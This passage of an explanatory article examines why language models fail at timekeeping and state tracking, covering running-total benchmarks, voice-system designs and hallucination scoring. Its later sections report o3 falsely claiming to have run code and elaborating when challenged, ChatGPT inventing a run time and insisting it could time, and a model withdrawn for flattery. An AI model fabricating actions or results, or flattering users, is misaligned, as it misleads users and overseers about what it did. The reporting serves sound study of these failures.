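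They trained networks with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 updates and then tested them on lists of up to 64,000. Both versions of Gated DeltaNet fully learned the swap task at the training lengths, but transformers did not. On longer lists, the version with *β* up to 1 got worse immediately, while the extended version didn't get worse until the lists were roughly ten times as long as those in training. That is still well short of what the theory allows.

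This result may differ from that of Li and colleagues, whose transformers learned to track five objects over 100 rearrangements, because the training and tasks were different. Li and colleagues' training supplied the correct order after every rearrangement, whereas StateBench's examples gave the values only at the end of the list. Some of StateBench's lists were also longer and involved up to 16 variables.

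The version with *β* up to 1 did very well on the increment task, although an earlier proof had indicated that it couldn't even tell odd counts from even ones. That proof assumed exact arithmetic. With rounding to two decimal places, repeated multiplication by the same matrix can make a pair of values alternate between (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16), which is enough to record whether a count is odd or even.

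Architecture made much less difference for models trained on general text. The researchers compared Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, with a hybrid of the same size that also contains extended Gated DeltaNet layers. Each model chose among five possible final states. On swaps, neither model did better than guessing at any length, even with the best of six wordings of the task. On resets, they reached only about 90% accuracy. The hybrid's extra layers could carry out swaps, but its training apparently didn't teach it to use them that way.

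Training on code might help, because programs change variables and sometimes print their values along the way. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned rearrangement tasks into records of code sessions that included these printouts. Transformers still failed, but linear recurrent networks, a family that includes Gated DeltaNet, did very well if their update rule could track states. However, real code doesn't always show every change to a variable. When some of the changes were uncertain, linear networks could do worse than recurrent networks with more complex updates.

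### Keeping a running total

Most language models in use don't have to answer in a single pass, and many of their tasks involve simpler updates than swaps. Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could keep a running total, a task within TC0. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its value to the total. If "table" is worth 17 and "river" is worth −40, the total should be 17 after "table" and −23 after "river".

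The models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models kept answering correctly for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

The models also got worse at individual additions as the conversation went on. The researchers counted an update as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline isn't just the result of early mistakes carrying over into later totals.

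The decline might have happened because the growing context made the task harder, or because the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but wrong answers in the context still made them less accurate.

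Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". They suggest it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text. If a text contains many wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation.

Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may have weakened the models' tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the context. They also suggest that the earlier answers may have had less influence because the models didn't refer to them in their chains of thought.

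Other remedies gave mixed results. Removing older turns from the context helped, but this works only in tasks like this one, where the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns. Asking models to check their previous total at each turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks used up their context sooner. It made almost no difference to the Qwen3 models that already used a chain of thought, and these models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

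Something similar may happen in more realistic tasks. The researchers read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents and judged that the agents had built on their own earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on a simulated shopping site, and 48% on a set of household tasks. These estimates are rough because deciding whether a step was a mistake often takes judgment.

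In a further test, the models received all the words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, none of the models managed more than six words, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. With one, the leading models of 2025 did far better:

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
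| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

The theorem about TC0 can't explain the failures without a chain of thought, since addition lies within that class. A transformer could in principle learn to add much longer lists in a single pass. Order does matter when multiplying a series of 2 × 2 matrices, and without a chain of thought, the models couldn't reliably multiply even two.

### How small error rates add up

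If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the probability of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is

*0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

or 37%. The number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls to one half is *ln(0.5) / ln(p)*.

| Accuracy per step | Perfect run of 100 steps | Steps until a perfect run is as likely as not |
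|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 690 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete ten times as many steps before making a mistake, though the gain looks small in a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that single-step tests can make progress seem slower than it is.

In practice, a model's errors aren't independent, and its accuracy changes over a run. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn of the running total, but its chance of a perfect run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its average accuracy per turn must have been under 95.5%, so it must have become less accurate quite early.

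This kind of decline makes the simple formula too optimistic. If accuracy fell steadily from 99% to 95% over 100 steps, only about 5% of runs would be perfect. Errors can also cluster because some lists are harder than others, which makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of the lists and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but 57% of its runs over 100 steps would be perfect.

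Self-conditioning also makes errors cluster, since a run with one mistake is likely to have more. But it begins only after the first mistake, so it can't reduce the chance of a perfect run. It matters more in tasks where the model could otherwise recover from a single mistake, such as an agent's search through a website, than in the cup game, where the first mistake is usually enough to lose the ball.

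### Long lists and the models of 2026

StateBench also covers four models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They had to produce the final values instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on constants and resets. On increments and swaps, their accuracy declined as the lists grew and fell to chance level (close to zero in this format) somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. Judging by the benchmark's typical prompts, that is several hundred to a few thousand updates.

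The theorem about five cups could explain at most the failures on swaps, since the increment task is in TC0 and the models failed at that too. Long contexts and accumulated errors are more likely causes, because they affect both tasks.

The researchers don't report how much reasoning the models used or whether the models could run code, and either could change the result considerably. A model that wrote down every value would need thousands of tokens for the longer lists and would have to copy each value correctly. A model with a code tool could instead write a short program to do the updates, and the length of the list would hardly matter.

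## What speech adds: three designs of voice system

A stopwatch only has to count ticks, but a typed conversation contains none. A spoken conversation could supply them, because a microphone records at a steady rate even when no one is talking. Whether the silence reaches the language model depends on how the voice system works. ChatGPT has used three designs. OpenAI described them in July 2026, when it released GPT-Live, and *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by two of its engineers (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), gave more detail in August.

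To compare the designs, suppose a runner says "Go", leaves his phone on a bench with the voice session open, and comes back ten minutes later to ask for his time.

### Cascaded systems

The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded voice system, which ran three models in a row. The first turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. The language model couldn't start until a turn detector, a very small separate model, predicted that the user had finished speaking. If the prediction came too early, the system cut the user off, and if it came too late, the reply felt slow.

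When the runner says "Go", the detector picks up the silence that follows and ends his turn, and the chatbot replies that it is timing him. The microphone presumably stays on for the next ten minutes, since the system has to detect when he speaks again, but there are no words to transcribe. When he returns, the language model receives the text "I'm back. What was my time?" straight after its own last reply, just as it would have after five seconds. This is a fairly safe inference from the design, but OpenAI doesn't say what happened to the silence or whether its software added timestamps.

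Such a system uses silence mainly as a signal to start replying. For *InteractionBench*, a test of seven voice systems, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a cascade that ends a turn after half a second of silence. They played it 30 sentences, each with a 1.5-second pause in the middle, and it treated every pause as the end of the turn.

### Turn-based voice models

Advanced Voice Mode replaced the chain with a single model that took in and produced audio, so it could pick up tone and pacing that a transcript leaves out. A turn detector still decided when the model could begin. According to Uberti and Malkani, each turn in these earlier systems was "a discrete audio blob", meaning a separate recording.

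The runner's "Go" would be in one recording and "I'm back" in another. The ten minutes between them would be in neither, so the system most likely dropped that time. This makes it more probable that ChatGPT couldn't distinguish Husk's five seconds from a real run, but it is still an inference, because OpenAI doesn't say exactly where each recording began and ended. The model may well have received shorter silences, such as a hesitation in mid-sentence, in which case it could register a pause of half a second but not one of ten minutes.

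The AI company Thinking Machines agrees with this diagnosis. Its *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, argues that turn-based models with separate software for managing turns can't estimate time accurately. Its first example of a question they can't handle is "How long did it take me to run one mile?" The company was introducing a rival design, and it doesn't report a test of that question.

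Turn-based models also have trouble with countdowns, because they wait for the user to speak. Understanding AI's *ChatGPT gets confused easily in Advanced Voice Mode* describes a test with the phone's camera on, in which the reviewer asked ChatGPT to stop him when he got to the shark, and held up one stuffed animal after another. It said nothing when the shark appeared. Afterwards it listed all the animals, including the shark, in the right order, so the pictures had reached the model but hadn't prompted it to speak. A ten-minute timer like the one Caswell asked for would have the same problem, even if the model knew the time was up.

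### Full-duplex voice models

GPT-Live has no turn detector between the user and the model. The model receives audio continuously while producing its own, and many times a second it decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. The audio travels in short slices called frames, and Uberti and Malkani explain that the system has to deliver every frame on schedule.

While the runner is away, frames containing only background noise should therefore keep reaching the model. OpenAI doesn't state this outright, but the model could hardly decide many times a second whether to keep waiting if it received no input. However, He and colleagues found that GPT-Live's developer interface omits silent frames from the audio it sends back to the user. This affects only the model's output, but if OpenAI also removed silence from the incoming audio, the ticks would disappear again.

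Thinking Machines' model, TML-Interaction-Small, alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output. The company says silence remains part of the model's context.

### Ten minutes as 7,500 frames

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-Live's frame rate, but the rate of an older open model is public. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, introduced a full-duplex model of that name, partly to avoid the delay of several seconds that they found in cascaded systems. Moshi divides sound into 12.5 frames a second and runs one step per frame, as *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) explains. Each frame lasts 80 milliseconds and becomes eight audio tokens. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), every forward pass takes in the user's audio along with Moshi's own audio and text. A frame of silence counts as much as a frame of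 speech, so ten minutes produce

*10 × 60 × 12.5 = 7,500 frames*

| Time away | Moshi's frames (80 ms) | TML-Interaction-Small's input slices (200 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | about 62 | 25 |
| 1 minute | 750 | 300 |
| 10 minutes | 7,500 | 3,000 |
| 1 hour | 45,000 | 18,000 |

The two conversations with the same words are no longer identical inputs, because one contains about 62 frames between "Go" and "I'm back" and the other about 7,500. The 50% limit on accuracy therefore no longer applies.

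Moshi also removes the main weakness of token time for measuring the user's time. In a typed conversation, the number of seconds per token (*V*) varies with how long the user waits before sending a message. In Moshi, *V* is 0.08 seconds per frame for both sides of the conversation. A model with access to this figure and the number of frames could multiply them to get the elapsed time.

The count could be off by 125 frames in 7,500, or about 1.7%, and the answer would still be within ten seconds of the true time. The model also might not need to count one frame at a time. Since the network receives information about position, it could in principle compare the position of "Go" with the position of "I'm back".

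### Losing the count

Frames at a fixed rate give a model a way to keep time, but the model still has to learn to use it. Recorded conversations probably contain few ten-minute silences followed by a statement of how long they lasted, so ordinary training would offer little practice. A model could learn to time the half-second gaps between speakers very well and still be unable to tell how long a ten-minute silence of 7,500 frames lasted.

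Long calls present a second difficulty, because every frame adds to the context, which eventually exceeds what the model can read. GPT-Live's software then compacts the context, replacing the old material with a shorter version. According to Uberti and Malkani, the system avoids interrupting the call by preparing a second copy of the model with the shortened context, running both copies side by side for a while, and switching to the new one when it is ready.

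The user notices nothing, but the new copy may have lost the start of the run. This does no harm if the shortened context includes the time the run started, but if it includes only the user's request for a timed mile, the model has no way to work out how many frames have passed since "Go". OpenAI doesn't explain what the shortened version contains or how long a call can last before the software makes one. This matters because ordinary calls can be long. Willison (2026), who tried GPT-Live before its release, once talked to it for an hour while walking his dog, which would be 45,000 frames at Moshi's rate. Thinking Machines lists very long sessions among the unsolved problems of its model.

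Delegation could also lose timing information. When a question needs more thought, GPT-Live hands it to a stronger model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 probably receives the conversation as written messages, though OpenAI doesn't say so. If it does, it gets the runner's words without the silence between them, as a text model would. Timestamps on the messages would solve this. The necessary information exists, because the software that divides the conversation into messages for ChatGPT's screen uses timing signals.

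The servers keep time in other ways too. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live and bills them by the second, so its software must track how long each session has lasted. He and colleagues also found a session clock in the data that GPT-Live's server returns. Over long conversations it ran ahead of their recordings, typically by 6%. Such a clock would show a ten-minute run as 10 minutes 36 seconds, which is too inaccurate for a stopwatch but much closer than a guess. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model can read this clock.

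### The pressure to answer at once

A voice model has little time to reason before it replies, even when it has all the information it needs. People often start talking slightly before the other person has finished, by a median of 151 milliseconds in one collection of conversations that He and colleagues cite. Uberti and Malkani aim for a response in less than a second. At 0.02 seconds per token, a model can generate a 50-token chain of thought in one second. In the negotiation experiments, GPT-5 generated about 1,800 tokens before each message, which at this speed would mean 36 seconds of silence. ChatGPT's older voice mode was also at a disadvantage because it ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, before long chains of thought became common.

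In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA), Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared voice systems with text models on the same questions. They took questions from five text benchmarks on competition mathematics, web research, graduate-level science, long documents and general facts. They removed questions that depend on diagrams or require listeners to remember too much, and rewrote the rest so that numbers and symbols could be spoken. This left 2,931 questions, which they put to 12 voice systems and several text models. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent.

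| System | Kind | Mathematics | Average of five subjects | Seconds until it starts to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Voice | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (audio) | Voice | 3.5 | 10.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-realtime | Voice | 6.1 | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| LiveAnswer | Cascade with GPT-5 | 59.1 | 27.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | Text | 10.4 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, low effort | Text | 74.8 | 51.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5, high effort | Text | 63.5 | 54.0 | 35.9 |

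Lin and colleagues emphasise the gap of about 40 percentage points between GPT-realtime and GPT-5 at low effort. They suspect the gap arises because the voice model has to speak immediately. A text model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again before it shows an answer, while a voice model can't take back what it has already said.

The row for GPT-4o suggests that speech itself accounts for only a small part of the gap. GPT-4o answered in text without a long chain of thought, and it scored only about five points higher than GPT-realtime. Most of the gap seems to be between models that reason at length and models that don't. Lin and colleagues deliberately chose the strongest text models, and they acknowledge that their comparison can't isolate the effect of speech because the systems differ in many other ways.

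They also tested whether more time would help. Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, has a thinking mode that increased its delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, but its average accuracy fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. The model was already weak, so this result is little evidence about stronger ones. In LiveAnswer, which the researchers built, GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model turned it into speech. This helped a great deal in mathematics. But on questions about long documents, many of which required exact wording, LiveAnswer scored 0.2%, compared with 80.8% for GPT-5 at low effort in text. The faster model evidently lost or altered details when it put GPT-5's answers into its own words, and any system that delegates runs a similar risk.

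When GPT-realtime and Gemini's audio model failed, they tended to give a fluent but wrong final answer rather than stop without one. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a design that avoids silence. The behavior resembles ChatGPT's quick, confident "10 minutes and 12 seconds".

Newer voice models gain much more from reasoning. On BigBench Audio, a test of reasoning from spoken questions, Thinking Machines lists these results:

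| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning or a background model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 71.8% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 71.3% | 96.6% |
| TML-Interaction-Small | 75.7% | 96.5% |

In a separate test of turn-taking, higher reasoning settings raised GPT-Realtime-2's delay from 1.18 to 1.63 seconds and Gemini's from 0.57 to 0.94. That test used different questions, so the models may have taken longer on BigBench Audio. The BigBench Audio results don't include text models, so they don't repeat VERA's comparison, but they are strong evidence that voice models can benefit from extra thinking.

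### Speaking on cue, in tempo or after a pause

VERA tests whether a voice model answers correctly, regardless of when it answers. *Game-Time* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether voice models can also follow instructions about timing. It has 700 basic items, such as counting, repeating a sentence or naming things that rhyme, and 775 that add a timing requirement.

| Demand | Items |
|---|---|
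| Finish within a given time | 250 |
| Take at least a given time | 175 |
| Stay silent for a given number of seconds, then answer | 100 |
| Leave a fixed gap between words | 100 |
| Match the tempo of the user's example | 100 |
| Repeat the user's words while he is still speaking | 25 |
| Play rock paper scissors, speaking on "shoot" | 25 |

Chang and colleagues tested Moshi and two other open systems, as well as Google's Gemini Live and OpenAI's GPT-realtime. Software transcribed both sides of each conversation with the time of every word, and another language model judged the results. To check the judge, they had three people rate each of 20 samples per task, and the correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.68. For demands such as a ten-second silence, they think the automatic judge may be better than the human raters because it has the exact times.

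GPT-realtime did well on most of the basic tasks, but nearly all the systems got much worse when timing mattered. They did comparatively well at speaking quickly or slowly but failed at staying silent for a set time. Even the commercial systems had difficulty keeping a tempo and speaking in time with the user.

The failure to stay silent is the most relevant to timers. In principle, a model that generates audio could stay silent for ten seconds by producing the right number of silent frames, which is 125 at Moshi's rate. It would only have to time its own output, so a lost recording of the user's silence can't explain the failure. Moshi's result is hard to interpret because it also struggled with the basic tasks and may not have followed the instruction. GPT-realtime could usually follow basic instructions, so its failure is better evidence of a problem with time.

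The researchers also built a system to show the best possible performance. It gave a text model the exact time of every word the user spoke, including words still to come, and the model wrote a script with pauses for a speech synthesiser. In rock paper scissors, the model inserted a 6.9-second pause so that "scissors!" coincided with the user's "shoot". The system couldn't work live, because no system knows in advance when the user will speak. But it suggests that a text model can plan timing when it receives the times as text and other software produces the pauses.

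### Tests of full-duplex models in 2026

Thinking Machines made an internal test called TimeSpeak, in which the user might ask the model for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds. An answer counts only if it has the right content and comes at the right time. The test is closer to a countdown than to a stopwatch, since the model has to act at a given time instead of reporting how much time has passed. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* reports the company as saying that no existing model can meaningfully perform such tasks, but in the company's text that sentence follows three video tests and appears to refer only to those.

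In September 2026, He et al. independently tested seven systems, including GPT-Live, for which they found no earlier published benchmark results. Their timing scenarios concern the rhythm of conversation, such as waiting while the user pauses, answering promptly and stopping when the user interrupts. GPT-Live passed 86% of these scenarios, the best result of the seven.

But part of this came from a slow connection. The researchers estimated that GPT-Live's server typically produced each sound about 1.5 seconds before it arrived. When they removed this delay, the score fell to 56%. Almost all of the drop came from two scenarios, waiting through pauses in the middle of a sentence and answering promptly at the end of one. GPT-Live passed 21 fewer of the 30 items in each. It seemed to the user to wait through 23 pauses, but by the server's clock it waited through only two. It had usually started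 talking during the pause, but its words arrived after the user had resumed. It had also often begun its answers up to half a second before the user finished.

This doesn't fit well with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Voice now waits when the user takes a moment to think. But the conditions may have made GPT-Live look worse than it usually is. The researchers had told it to jump in and correct grammar if the user asked, which may have made it more likely to interrupt. In a few of the pauses, it corrected grammar without being asked. OpenAI's app also connects differently, so the delay there may be different.

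Of the other tasks in *InteractionBench*, the countdown comes closest to timekeeping. The model counts down aloud and finishes on an agreed word. GPT-Live passed nine of ten, GPT-Realtime eight and Moshi none. This is some progress since the GPT-4o voice mode. Al-Sibai reports in *ChatGPT Voice Mode Is Having Serious Trouble Counting to 100* that when a user asked it to count to 100 without pausing for breath, it jumped from 28 back to 24, then on to 29, and stopped in the early 70s. But *InteractionBench* checks only the order of the numbers and the final word, so a countdown from ten could take five seconds or fifty and still pass.

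*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test of 14 models, not including GPT-Live. The test covers eight actions, such as waiting, taking a turn, interrupting and resuming after an interruption. It checks whether the model takes each action at the right moment and whether what it does next makes sense. The 4,691 test cases contain 12.44 hours of audio, an average of less than ten seconds each, so a model could get them all right without being able to tell five minutes from ten.

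### What OpenAI measured at the launch

OpenAI says continuous audio helps GPT-Live "maintain a better sense of time". This is a modest claim, because the earlier model may have received no trace of long silences. OpenAI's launch tests don't examine the claim. Most of the figures below come from *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* and refer to GPT-Live-1, with high reasoning effort for GPQA and BrowseComp.

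| Test | What it involves | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | Conversations of 5 to 10 minutes | Preferred 75.7% of the time | |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 84.2% | 45.3% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 75.2% | 0.7% |
| τ³-Voice Telecom | Customer support for a telecoms company | Higher | Lower |

The largest gains are on GPQA and BrowseComp, where GPT-Live can pass the question to GPT-5.5. These scores show that delegation works, but they are little evidence of what the voice model can do by itself. VERA took its science and web questions from the same two benchmarks, and GPT-realtime scored 13.0% on the science questions and 0.8% on the web questions. The scores aren't directly comparable, because VERA selected and rewrote the questions, but GPT-Live's results suggest that a voice system can now reason far better when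 a stronger model works in the background.

For the support test, OpenAI used its own version of the benchmark with a customised simulated customer. The human raters judged turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and how natural the conversation felt. A model can improve on all of these by getting better at choosing when to speak, without needing to know how long the user has been silent.

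A test of elapsed time would keep the runner's words the same, vary only the length of the silence, from five seconds to an hour, and turn off any clock or timer tool. If GPT-Live's answers increased with the length of the silence, that would suggest it uses its frames. If its answers were accurate for short silences but much less accurate in long calls, that would suggest compaction was the cause. Muting the microphone for part of the run would show whether the model depends on incoming sound.

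Such a test would take little work compared with the rest of the launch. OpenAI's raters were already talking to both models for five to ten minutes at a time, long enough for them to ask at the end how long the conversation had lasted.

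## Why the model says it measured something

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a report on a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch. In Transluce's tests, o3 had no tool for running code, yet its replies to users included claims that it had run Python programs to get its answers.

The researchers collected their own conversations with o3 and many between o3 and another language model, and used software to search the transcripts for patterns. When a user challenged one of these claims, o3 often added detail instead of withdrawing it. In one conversation, it wrote that it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it presented a number as a tested prime. When the user objected that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the error to a copying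 mistake.

Transluce described the fabrications as frequent, and found them more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But many of its conversations were meant to provoke such claims, so they can't give a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document from that August, comes closer to one. It confirms that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. It also reports that a monitoring program read the chains of thought behind a large, representative set of conversations and flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive, and about 2.1% of those from a nearly finished GPT-5. These figures cover several kinds of deception, some of them minor. On OpenAI's internal test data, 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones.

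### Questions about a chart that isn't there

In the mile run, the model probably didn't receive the elapsed time as an input. OpenAI tested a similar case by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. A model asked to read a value off a missing chart should reply that it can't see one. OpenAI classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for the thinking version of GPT-5.

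OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for something very similar by giving it tasks it couldn't complete and rewarding it for admitting this. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle that was impossible to remove, some relied on web tools that OpenAI had disabled, and some were missing an important part of the request, such as an image. On AbstentionBench, a broader test that includes unanswerable and badly posed questions, GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases in which it should decline and o3 recognised 44%. That gain is much smaller, which suggests that GPT-5 had learned to handle missing images better than to decline in general.

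Four months later, the improvement was gone. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on the test for two newer models and separates the prompts that demand an exact output format from the rest.

| Model (thinking version) | Reported | Prompts | Answered without the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | All | 87% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | All | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | December 2025 | Exact format | 34.3% |
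| GPT-5.1 | December 2025 | Looser format | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Exact format | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Looser format | 54% |

OpenAI's explanation is that some prompts contained orders such as "Only output an integer", and GPT-5.2 put the required format ahead of declining. This accounts for only part of the rise. With the looser prompts GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time, 20 percentage points more than GPT-5.1, and an exact format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. (The August and December figures may not be strictly comparable, since OpenAI described the first as the share of deceptive responses and the second as the share in which the model attempted an answer.)

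The detail in an answer doesn't help listeners spot an invented measurement. In *MIRAGE* (2026), models that received no image still described one in their chains of thought, and these descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images. The seconds in "10 minutes and 12 seconds" misled listeners in the same way.

One explanation is that the models were never trained on questions with missing input. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the training data for such models never include a question without its image, so when an image is missing in use, the model invents a likely one from the wording of the question. In training, a model that ignores the image can do almost as well as one that uses it. Across ten subject areas, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46% of the questions. The invented images also tend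 to contain striking findings, because people mostly publish images that show something notable.

A similar bias could affect timing, since the training text probably contains few conversations in which a person timing a friend admits to forgetting to start the stopwatch.

### Why guessing pays

Scoring may also discourage a model from declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide the problem into two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate text. They prove that this produces errors even if every document is correct, because some facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a birthday from a name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

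Later training turns the model into an assistant and should reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers undermine this training by judging models mainly on tests that award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model with probability *p* of guessing correctly has an expected score of *p* if it guesses and zero if it answers "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. Of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing an invented claim.

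Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. They choose a confidence threshold *t* and set the penalty at *t/(1 − t)*, so the expected score for answering is

*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

This is zero when *p = t*, positive above it and negative below. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which looks like a slip, because a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.) The expected score becomes

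*p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3*

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 | 0 |

The last row covers the case where the runner is equally likely to have been away for any whole number of minutes from one to twenty. A model with no clock that names a time gains a twentieth of a point on average if there is no penalty, and loses almost three points if there is one.

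OpenAI's tests of two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much the choice matters. Neither model had web access. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, so it almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined about half the questions. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it would average −2.01 per question, against −0.56 for the newer model. Both would have scored higher by declining every question, though a model that knew about the penalty might have declined more often.

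In May 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### How far scoring explains the mile run

Benchmarks usually measure a model after its training, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the paper, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Their scoring must therefore influence the model either through developers, who keep the training methods that raise scores, or through training rewards that follow the same scoring rule. The second route is plausible, because OpenAI acknowledges that reinforcement learning can teach a model to sound confident when its own reasoning is uncertain, if that earns a high reward.

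GPT-5's training offers some support too, since OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting failure and it made false claims less often than o3. But the two models differed in many other ways, and the new training both rewarded declining and included requests with missing parts, which the earlier data had lacked. The results therefore can't separate the scoring explanation from the one about absent images. Training one copy of a model with only the penalties and another with only the incomplete requests would separate them.

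This difference affects whether penalizing errors will help. A penalty works only if the model assigns a low probability to answers it has no basis for. If it has filled in the missing chart and treats the result as real, it may assign its answer a high probability and give it despite the penalty.

Permission to decline doesn't always help either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, adding "If you know, just respond with DD-MM", and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Husk told ChatGPT it was okay to admit it couldn't time him, and this also failed. Kalai and colleagues could reply that a habit acquired in training persists when answers aren't being graded. They describe models as always being in "test-taking" mode.

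The mathematics of pretraining applies less well to the mile run than the scoring argument. An earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala had no notion of truth beyond the training documents, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. By that definition, even a correctly measured time for this morning's run would be a hallucination, because no training document contains it. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors. But it assumes that the prompt and response are enough to tell them apart, and it lists errors that depend on hidden context as a limitation. Husk's time is one of these errors, because nobody can tell from the words alone whether it is right. The scoring argument still applies, because it requires only that a guess has some chance of earning a point.

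The scoring argument can't easily explain why ChatGPT stuck to its figure. Once Husk had told it that the run took two seconds, that was the best guess, and a good test-taker would have switched to it. Training a model to please its users should also have led it to accept Husk's figure. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

Transluce suggested a cause for o3's stubbornness that may also apply here. OpenAI's software discarded the model's chain of thought after each reply, so when a user asked how it had found a number, o3 had no record of what it had done and could only produce a plausible story. ChatGPT's older voice mode may have had no chain of thought to lose, but it was in a similar position. If its context contained its promise to time the run and nothing about whether a timer had started, the natural reading was that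 it had timed the run. Sinha and colleagues' finding on running totals, that wrong answers in the context made further wrong answers more likely, is consistent with this explanation.

Researchers could test this by deleting the model's promise and its first figure from the conversation, then having the user ask again whether it had really timed him. If the answer changed to no, the earlier text had caused the model to repeat its claim. If the answer was still yes, the cause would more likely be the model's training.

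### What a model can know about its own tools

Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s refusal to admit mistakes is getting out of hand* reports that ChatGPT also insisted to Husk, "I definitely have a time capability". A language model can't inspect the software around it to check such a claim. Its information about its tools comes from its instructions, where the host software lists them, and from whatever it learned in training about assistants like itself.

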